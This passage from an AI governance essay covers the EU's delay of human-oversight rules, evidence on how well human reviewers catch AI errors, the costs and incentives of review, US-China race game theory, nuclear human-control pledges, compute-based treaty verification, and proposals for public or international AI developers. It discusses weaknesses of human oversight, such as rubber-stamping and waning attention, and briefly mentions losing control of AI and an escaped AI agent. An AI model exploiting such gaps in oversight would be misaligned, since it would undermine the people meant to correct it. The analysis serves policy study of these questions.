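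Politicians instead emphasised competitiveness when discussing the change. The Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in the Council's statement on the final vote, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The statement traces the wider simplification programme to EU leaders' response to two reports, one of them Mario Draghi's on European competitiveness. The Regulation also mentions competitiveness, but as a reason to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product-safety laws, not as a reason for the new date.

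Competition alone therefore does not explain the delay to human oversight. Companies would have struggled to comply without standards even if Europe had no rivals. But the politicians who write oversight rules also worry about falling behind, and in this case both that worry and the practical difficulties favored delay.

Two other changes in the Regulation may matter as much as the date. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release systems early, although AI products change so often that many will soon lose the exemption. The Regulation also weakens a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but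 need not guarantee any particular level of it. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Lawmakers required human oversight for years before the AI Act. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

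Each approach has a weakness. An organisation can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to approve them all, so the law may encourage rubber-stamping. None of the policies that demanded meaningful oversight defined it. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that they do not, and that they tend to follow bad recommendations and reject good ones.

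Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk-assessment tools, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts neglect and abuse. Overseers can therefore correct a tool's errors in some settings, but legislators cannot assume that they will.

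*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 controlled experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23; 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better.

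Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 70 percent of those without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

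People usually do better work with an AI's help, but when the AI is already better than the person at a task, adding the person tends to make the results worse. This is a problem for any rule that requires a human reviewer, because AI will overtake people at more tasks as it improves. A company that drops its reviewers may then cut both its costs and its error rate, and a regulator who wants to keep them will need a reason other than average accuracy.

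An average gives little weight to one disastrous mistake among thousands of good decisions, which is the kind of mistake the overviews warn about. Most experiments also provide little evidence about a trained overseer who watches for a rare failure. Results vary so widely between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular bank or hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a loan officer might add more by interviewing the applicant than by approving a finished recommendation.

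### Losing the skill to oversee

An overseer has to know how to do the work, and may forget how. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations that doctors carried out without the system in the three months before its introduction with those they carried out without it in the three months after.

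When the doctors worked unaided, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall was not a failure to learn. It happened within months, whereas the overviews describe enfeeblement as taking years. But the study was observational, and differences in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. The study also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered if the clinics had switched the system off permanently.

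The pooled experiments cannot settle whether automation erodes people's skills, because they measure performance on a task and not what people can still do afterwards. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder and erode the operator's skills. The operator gets less practice and has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong.

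### What review costs

Suppose a lender's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to check each one. If a proper check takes five minutes, the lender needs 50,000 minutes of review a day, or about 104 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days. If business grows to 100,000 decisions a day and the lender keeps the same staff, reviewers have 30 seconds for each decision. A person still approves every loan, which satisfies the letter of the law, but nobody can read a loan application in that time.

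A rival checks only 5 percent of its decisions but gives each of those the full five minutes. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $30, the choices at 100,000 decisions a day look like this:

| | Decisions checked | Time per check | Reviewers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lender | All | 5 minutes | 1,042 | $250,000 |
| Lender that keeps its old staff | All | 30 seconds | 104 | $25,000 |
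| Rival | 5 percent | 5 minutes | 52 | $12,500 |

The careful lender pays $2.50 per decision, while its rival pays 12.5 cents. In a business with thin margins, that gap would be hard to survive for long.

The rival's lighter checking is not necessarily irresponsible. If the AI makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 1 percent wrong, and reviewers spot 80 percent of the errors they see, checking every decision catches 800 errors a day and checking a random 5 percent catches 40. But if the rival can tell which cases are risky, and half of all the errors fall in the 5 percent it chooses to check, it catches 400, half as many as the careful lender for a twentieth of the money. Article 14 does not require a person to look at every decision, so the rival may also be acting within the law.

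The careful lender spends about $310 to catch each error. It will pay this willingly if a bad loan loses it thousands of dollars, but it has much less reason to pay if the usual error is refusing someone who would have repaid, because most of that harm falls on the applicant. If the AI improves until it gets only one decision in a thousand wrong, catching each error will cost about $3,100, so the business case for review weakens as the AI gets better.

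### The rising price of attention

This assumes that reviewers who have five minutes spend them reviewing. Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* that motivating careful oversight becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who nearly always finds that the AI was right has little reason to keep checking.

The lender's reviewers, for example, each spend five minutes per case and see 96 cases a day. If the AI gets 1 percent of cases wrong, an attentive reviewer will find about one error a day; at 0.01 percent, about one every five months. Suppose that reading a case properly, instead of clicking "approve", takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents. The expected penalty for skipping it must then be at least 50 cents per case to make the effort worthwhile. That requires a penalty of $50 per missed error if one case in a hundred contains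 an error, but $5,000, or about a month's pay, if one in ten thousand does.

Few employers can fine staff a month's pay for one oversight. They would have to pay reviewers well above the going rate, so that losing the job would cost them as much as the fine, or accept that reviewers will be inattentive. They could offer a bonus for each error found, but a large bonus also encourages false alarms.

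People also give up checking even without pressure from competitors. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) studied how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where the user can usually test the result and undo it. It works much less well for decisions that take effect at once, and it depends on the user still being able to recognize trouble.

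### How the overseer gets the blame

A reviewer with 30 seconds per case handles about 960 cases in an eight-hour day. If the AI gets 1 percent of them wrong, the reviewer has to catch nearly ten bad decisions a day. An applicant who asks who approved one that got through will be given the reviewer's name, even though the employer set the workload and the vendor built the system.

Green shows how official documents let vendors and agencies shift blame for a tool's errors to the people who use it. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, wrote that staff should use their professional judgement and override its score where appropriate. Allegheny County stressed that its supervisors have full discretion over which reports to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to consult risk scores in sentencing because the judges remained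 free to decide how much weight to give them. In each case the final decision belongs to the person using the tool, so when the tool is wrong, the vendor can reply that the user should have overruled it, and the agency can blame its employee.

Green concludes that oversight policies make faulty tools look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto lower-level staff. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that military leaders will instead blame failures in their automated systems to escape responsibility for violations of the laws of war. In both cases, the people who chose to automate avoid accountability.

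If reviewers absorb the blame for errors, automation costs the employer less than it should, unless legal liability extends beyond the reviewer. Nominal oversight can then speed up the replacement of people, because a company can protect itself cheaply by keeping a few of them to sign off on automated decisions.

### Are such limits only stopgaps?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI takeover. It includes mandatory human oversight among the measures worth trying, but predicts that limits on AI's influence will serve "mostly as stopgaps". Such limits often mean forgoing something valuable that AI could have provided, and the more people forgo, the stronger their motive to get around the limits.

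The lender would save $237,500 a day by switching from full review to its rival's practice. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, switching may also improve the lender's decisions. Both incentives to switch grow as AI improves, so the rule will be hardest to maintain when the most capable systems arrive, which is when, according to the overviews, it matters most.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. If some states forgo the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in charge and others do not, the states whose people have the least control may end up with the most powerful economies. They also doubt that humans could review complicated government decisions on their own, since they may need AI systems to understand them. They still think stopgaps could be important steps towards more robust solutions.

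The argument is persuasive that competition works against human oversight, but less persuasive that the pressure is strong everywhere. A motive to evade a rule matters less when evasion is easy to detect. Competition between countries also affects some decisions far more than others. A court or benefits office does not lose cases to a foreign competitor, and a lender whose domestic rivals must all employ reviewers can pass much of the cost on to borrowers. Armies and exporters, however, face foreign rivals that may not be bound by the same rules. A limit on automation could therefore last for decades in a welfare ministry but fail within a few years in a logistics company.

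### A rule that an inspector can check

The best reply to the stopgap argument is a rule that is harder to satisfy with nominal oversight. Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee a system. A stricter rule would set requirements for how many people actually oversee it, for how long, and how well.

A regulator could begin by setting requirements for staffing and time. If a rule requires five minutes of a qualified person's attention for each loan decision, a reviewer can clear at most 96 in an eight-hour day, and an inspector can check this by comparing the lender's payroll with the system's logs. Unlike Article 14, such a rule also adds $2.50 to the cost of every automated decision, which reduces the gain from automating it, much as a charge on automation would. The rule would also bind every lender in the market.

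An employee can still spend five minutes on a case without paying attention to it, so the rule would also need to require tests of attention. An employer or inspector can add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test screeners similarly, using software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers catch 400 of 500 planted errors, the inspector knows that they catch about 80 percent of errors of that kind, give or take four percentage points.

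Planted errors also reduce the penalty needed to make careful reading worthwhile. If 2 percent of cases contain a planted error, each reviewer meets about two a day no matter how reliable the AI becomes, and the necessary penalty falls from $5,000 to $25. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, and nobody can plant an unforeseen kind of error, which may be the kind that matters most in a very capable system.

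Neither measure preserves people's ability to do the job without AI. To maintain it, they would have to decide some cases before seeing the system's answer. This would also let the employer keep comparing its staff with the AI. No one knows how much practice is enough, but the Polish study is discouraging because the doctors whose detection rate fell were still doing many examinations without AI. If the AI is more accurate, practicing on live cases also means that some patients get the worse examination. Old or simulated cases would avoid this, but the employer would have to pay skilled people for work it cannot sell.

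Green would step in earlier, before an organisation adopts the system. A government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. If the evidence showed that people could not catch the system's errors, the agency could not use the promise of oversight to justify adopting it. Green designed this process for governments, and it would be harder to impose on private companies, which can argue that they would lose business to rivals during the delay.

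All of these measures are expensive, and the EU has just postponed a rule that requires none of them. At five minutes per decision, a lender making 100,000 decisions a day would need more than a thousand reviewers, and no country has enough qualified people to review the millions of decisions that AI systems could soon make every day. Legislators would have to reserve careful review for a short list of decisions, starting with the irreversible ones that Hendrycks and colleagues single out. Machines would still take over the many small decisions not on the list, although together these may account for most of the know-how that people stand to lose.

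## International agreements on AI

A country that makes its companies test AI carefully, or keeps officers in charge of its weapons, may lose ground to countries that do neither. Hendrycks and colleagues propose international coordination because states can keep high standards more easily if they don't expect others to undercut them. They add that the most effective agreements would include strong ways to verify compliance and act against violators.

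Coordination can take the form of an informal agreement, a technical standard or a treaty. Leaders can reach an informal agreement, such as a joint statement, in a single meeting, but they can abandon it with little consequence. A technical standard, such as a common method for testing models, can spread without threats if it helps companies sell in each other's markets, though it does little when a company gains more by ignoring it. A treaty binds states under international law and can give inspectors a right of entry, but it usually takes years to negotiate, and no world police force can enforce it.

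### A race between two states

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a table to represent the view, which they reject, that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Only how the payoffs rank matters to the argument, so the sums below are illustrations.

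| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

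Verification and penalties change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a racing state with probability *q* and it then suffers a penalty *F*, which lowers its average payoff from racing by *qF*. If *qF* exceeds 1, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, and if *qF* exceeds 2, it does better by holding back even if the rival races.

If inspectors catch four in five cheats, a penalty above 1.25 meets the first condition and one above 2.5 meets the second. If they catch one in ten, the penalties must exceed 10 and 20 respectively. Winning the race outright is worth only 4, so threatening harsh penalties is a poor substitute for good inspection.

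Someone also has to impose the penalty. A court can fine a company, but the United States and China would have to punish each other, and the most readily available punishment is to start racing as well. Whether that deters cheating depends on how quickly each side can detect it. Suppose the payoffs recur every year. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival notices, after which both race and get 2 a year. If a state values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, and detection takes *k* years, it gains nothing by cheating as long as *dᵏ* is at least one half.

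If a state is patient, with *d* at 0.9, inspectors can take up to six years to expose a rival's cheating. If it believes the race has an even chance of ending for good each year, *d* is about 0.5 and inspectors would have to expose the cheating within one year. In Han and colleagues' model, too, the threat of retaliation restrains rivals only in a long race. Governments therefore need much faster inspection if they believe powerful AI is close than if they think it is decades away.

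### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs. They argue that racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, of war to stop a rival from winning, and of repeated disruptions that societies cannot absorb, and that the winner would suffer from all of these too. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest.

Suppose the shared danger lowers each state's payoff by 1.5 whenever either one races. Racing against a restrained rival now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, racing brings 0.5 and holding back brings −1.5. Each state therefore does best by matching the other. That makes an agreement easier, because it no longer has to deter a state that would gain by cheating and only has to convince each state that the other is holding back. This fits the position of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,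 who accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but argue that a state can influence what its opponent does.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not obviously behave like a country racing to superintelligence, and that most of the talk of such a race comes from the United States. The US government has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They warn that talk of a race could cause one.

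The best reply to them comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it for safety. This works only if the rival doesn't attack while it is behind and the leader actually slows down when needed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either condition will hold, pointing out that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do as intended.

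That doubt also weakens the case for an agreement. A government that thinks the danger is remote will not count the loss of 1.5, so it will still face the payoffs in the original table and will race.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow agreement is a useful test of what states can agree on.

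The statement needed the consent of only two governments and covered one decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons, which neither had ever had to make against the other. No company earns money by automating that decision. A president also has a personal reason not to hand it over, since doing so means giving up the greatest power of the office. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit" for much the same reason, that fully autonomous nuclear weapons were never very likely.

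Rendall and colleagues think that automating launch decisions could tempt countries that are losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A public commitment by the strongest powers may make that choice harder to defend.

The statement provides no means of checking compliance, and it is hard to see how it could. To prove compliance, a state would have to show its rival how its launch system works, including its weak points, and it could still change the software after the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends limits that states impose on themselves, partly because international restrictions on AI are hard to verify. Self-imposed limits suit this case well because a country that automates its launch decision endangers itself first.

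The nuclear powers also have not agreed on what human control means. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains the usual distinction between a weapon with a human "in the loop", which needs a person to select the target and authorise the attack, and one with a human "on the loop", which can attack unless a person steps in. Russia has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or key terms.

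Another gap in the wording is that it covers the decision to use a weapon but not the information behind it. A president with ten minutes to respond to an attack that an AI system has detected, assessed and summarised still makes the decision, much as a loan reviewer with 30 seconds still approves the loan. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had already promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing the decision as well as carrying it out. The United States repeated a version of that promise in May 2026.

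India and Pakistan have made similar statements, so seven of the nine nuclear-armed states now support the principle in some form. But the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that no major nuclear powers were discussing how to implement or enforce it. Another 2026 piece from the association, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

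The most important follow-up came in November 2026, when Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

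The agreement covers much more than nuclear launch, so it is harder to keep. Commanders gain speed by automating air defence or the choice of targets, so the personal interest that helps keep nuclear decisions under human control is weaker here. The word "major" is also a weakness, because two armies could automate many small responses, each below the threshold, and find themselves in a large battle that nobody decided to start. Hendrycks and colleagues warned of roughly this in 2023.

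### Talks, summits and the United Nations

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings describes in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two years later, China was the one that wanted technical talks, according to Quartz (2026). In May 2026, Bessent said he aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The payoff table hardly applies to that problem, because neither government gains when a terrorist group obtains a dangerous model.

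China and the United States held their first dialogue under the new arrangement in September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The visit did produce a plan for a channel through which the two governments can report AI incidents, and a November date for further talks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit but quotes a Beijing analyst who saw an effort to make stability more durable.

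Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this, and also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the same reasoning as in the payoff table.

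The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, the arms control term for an arrangement that reduces risk through openness without limiting either side's forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think such measures may suit the present better than limits, because governments are still deciding what they want from military AI. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but only if somebody answered. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

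Agreements at meetings with more countries have required less of the participants. Britain began a series of AI summits in 2023, and France hosted the February 2025 summit and India the one in February 2026. The summit declarations are not binding, yet the United States and Britain declined to sign the one in Paris. China has meanwhile formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If the world divided into two groups with separate standards, fewer parties would have to reach agreement, but each group would have more reason to fear the other.

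In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The panel summarises research and cannot inspect laboratories or give orders to states. It would be valuable if it persuaded governments that the shared danger is real. In the example above, raising a sceptical government's estimate of that danger from near zero to 1.5 would do more for restraint than a treaty that nobody could verify.

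### What an inspector could count

Some researchers want far stronger agreements. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of current AI development. Under their proposal, states would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, mainly by controlling specialised chips. States could later use these means to halt frontier development worldwide, perhaps for decades. Like the automatic triggers that Bengio and colleagues propose, the switch might win support from governments that disagree about the danger. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

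Other proposals include a joint international laboratory and a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress. Nearly all the ambitious proposals need some way to see what AI systems other countries are building.

Inspectors checked compliance with nuclear treaties by taking physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, without opening anything.

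Large training runs leave physical traces too. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the legal threshold in California and New York, would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. The chips and their cooling would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph such a site, grid operators know about it, and the few companies that make advanced chips know who bought them.

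Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can determine how the chips are being used. A data centre that trains a new model can look just like one that answers customers' questions, and inspectors have no instrument that distinguishes the two. They would need access to the chips' records or devices built into the chips, and a state might fear that either would expose its secrets. Even a full record of a training run would not show whether the resulting model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz stress that no method for examining a model's inner workings yet gives evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

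Better training methods will also reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to find. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 120 in five years, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty based on chips could therefore delay superintelligence by several years, perhaps more if it also slowed research into better methods, but it would become less effective every year.

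Gradual automation is much harder to detect, because using a model takes far less computing power than training one. If a model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or part of a word, and handles 10,000 of these to decide on a loan, a single chip of the kind just described could decide a loan every five seconds. The lender that makes 100,000 decisions a day could make them all with six chips, or a few dozen if it used them inefficiently, which is too few for anyone monitoring data centres by satellite to notice.

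To check compliance with a treaty on delegation to AI, an inspector would have to go inside a lender, for example, and see whether people or AI were making the decisions. Payrolls, logs and planted errors can help a national regulator do this in its own country, but few governments would let a rival's officials do the same in their ministries, banks and army headquarters. The treaty would also need statistics that barely exist yet, such as the share of decisions each country has handed to AI.

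### Competition through customers

Companies as well as governments bring foreign competition into a country. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some American companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and praised it as good, fast and cheap.

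Airbnb picked a good product at a low price, which required no government decision. If the United States and China agreed to limit their largest training runs, the models already on American companies' computers would keep working, and nobody could recall them. If the United States instead made American developers pay for expensive safety work, the developers would pass some of the cost on to their customers, who would have one more reason to download a foreign model.

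Washington could bar Chinese models from government contracts and support American open models as an alternative. This might reduce dependence on China, but not on AI. A company that replaces its planners with a model loses the same skills whether the model is American or Chinese, and a cheap domestic substitute could speed up the loss.

Competition of this kind is in one respect easier to control than an arms race, because a government can regulate sales to customers in its own country without agreement from other governments. The EU's AI rules already cover foreign developers that sell models there. A country could treat companies that deploy AI in the same way and require human review of every loan to its residents, whichever model recommends it. But it could not bind its exporters' foreign competitors in other markets, so its exporters would bear a cost there that their competitors do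 not.

### Why coordination may fail anyway

The most discouraging evidence comes from nuclear arms control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, even though it had nearly all the advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The weapons were physical objects that governments owned, they changed slowly, and the two sides had half a century of practice in counting them.

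Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI is harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it can advance a long way while diplomats are still negotiating. Restraint also costs more. A country that gives up a thousand warheads loses no economic output and saves money on maintenance, whereas a country that gives up automation has slower services and more expensive goods every day. If states could not keep a treaty that was cheap to obey and comparatively easy to check, they seem unlikely to keep an AI treaty that is expensive to obey and hard to check.

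The argument is strong, but it applies less to the developer race than to automation. New START was in force for fifteen years, and slowing frontier development for that long would be much more than anyone has achieved so far. A treaty on large training runs would also start with few parties, because the most capable models come from companies in two countries, and those countries' governments can license, inspect and close the companies. Some useful steps don't require a treaty. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Governments have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control.

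That reason is missing when a rival country merely automates too much. If officials in China's ministries forgot how to work without AI, the United States would not suffer at once and might even expect to benefit. Each government would also struggle to promise restraint on behalf of the millions of employers, officials and customers whose choices drive automation. No one controls the pace at which a whole economy hands over its work, so that pace is harder to negotiate over than missiles or training runs, which someone in each country does control.

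## Public control of general-purpose AI

If rival developers cannot agree to slow down, governments could replace them with a single developer. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this possibility in the last of their measures against the AI race. They argue that private companies may never adequately account for the risks they impose on others, so direct public control of general-purpose AI "may eventually be necessary". Their example is a joint effort by many nations to develop advanced AI and ensure its safety, much as countries collaborate on particle physics at CERN.

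The proposal is one paragraph long and leaves most of the design open. "Public control" can mean at least four things, which people often confuse:

- *Public ownership of models:* a state owns a developer, or enough of it to decide what it trains and releases.
- *A single international developer:* several states run one project together and forbid anyone else to compete with it.
- *Public funding of computing power:* a state helps pay for chips and data centres, which companies and researchers use for their own models.
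- *Government direction of private companies:* the owners stay private, but a state tells them what to build, change or withhold. Licensing is one form of this.

Among these forms of public control, only a single international developer would eliminate competition between developers. A country that owned its leading developer could race against other countries even harder than before, and cheap public computing power would help more competitors enter the race.

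### What a single owner changes

The race model of Han and colleagues shows why merging the rivals would help. At a 60 percent risk of disaster, two independent developers both cut corners and earn 30.6 each per round. If one owner controlled both, it would care only about their combined payoff:

| | Combined payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 102 |
| One safe, one unsafe | 62.3 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 |

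The owner chooses safety without any regulator or penalty, because it gains nothing when one of its developers takes the prize from the other.

A private monopoly would make the same choice, so these figures do not show that the owner should be public. The case for a public owner depends on harm to people other than the owner. An owner that counts only its own losses does better by rushing if the risk of disaster is below about a third, even though a 30 percent risk would horrify the public. A government has more reason to count harm to others, at least when they are its own voters. It has less reason to count harm to foreigners, which is an argument for an international owner.

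### From CERN to a consortium with a monopoly

CERN shows that states can share the cost and results of expensive research for decades. But it has never had a monopoly on particle physics, and the United States ran a competing collider until 2011. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Governments can accept these terms because discovering a particle first brings prestige but little money or military power. Advanced AI could bring a great deal of both. Several companies can already afford to build it, so a laboratory that merely copied CERN would be one more competitor.

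*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would prohibit everyone else from carrying out training runs above a set size, with a suggested cap of 10²⁴ operations. Member states would require cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of training runs, to block anything larger. Smaller runs above a lower threshold would face monitoring, reporting and audits. Members would eventually have to track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that did not join or broke the rules.

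Inside the consortium, researchers would start with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits. They would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may perform worse, and that a competitive market would then favour the unsafe ones. The consortium's monopoly is supposed to remove that competition so that researchers can work slowly.

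Any state could join, but few people would have access to the most advanced research. The consortium would choose staff for expertise, subject to security and conflict-of-interest checks, and would aim for broad international representation. The United States and China might lead the founding group. Singapore is one suggested site, partly because it has good relations with both.

The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, from systems built for narrow tasks. These would be fairly easy to share, since giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. Later, if general-purpose systems proved safe, members would divide the economic gains "equitably", though they could disagree about what that means. If every country received the same amount, each person in Singapore would get more than 200 times as much as each person in India. Dividing the gains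 by population would remove that gap but give small countries less reason to join.

The cap is low by current standards, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York. About 290 leading chips of 2023 would reach it in 100 days. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower it as training methods improve. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, as assumed above for a chip treaty, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years. A single one of those chips could exceed that in four months, so the monopoly would depend on monitoring very ordinary equipment.

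Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave open whether governments would agree to their proposal. The countries with the strongest AI companies would give up the most by joining, and without them the ban would have little effect.

### What governments have done

By December 2026 no group of states had created such a developer. The European Union has instead chosen to fund computing power. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports a plan for up to €10 billion from the EU and its member states and at least €20 billion from private investors. But according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member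 states are expected to match, and any further EU money depends on its next long-term budget.

Private companies can lead the EU's AI gigafactories and own the models produced there. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), consortia will build and operate the sites, while the EU's supercomputing body and participating states will buy computing time there. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the EU expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening.

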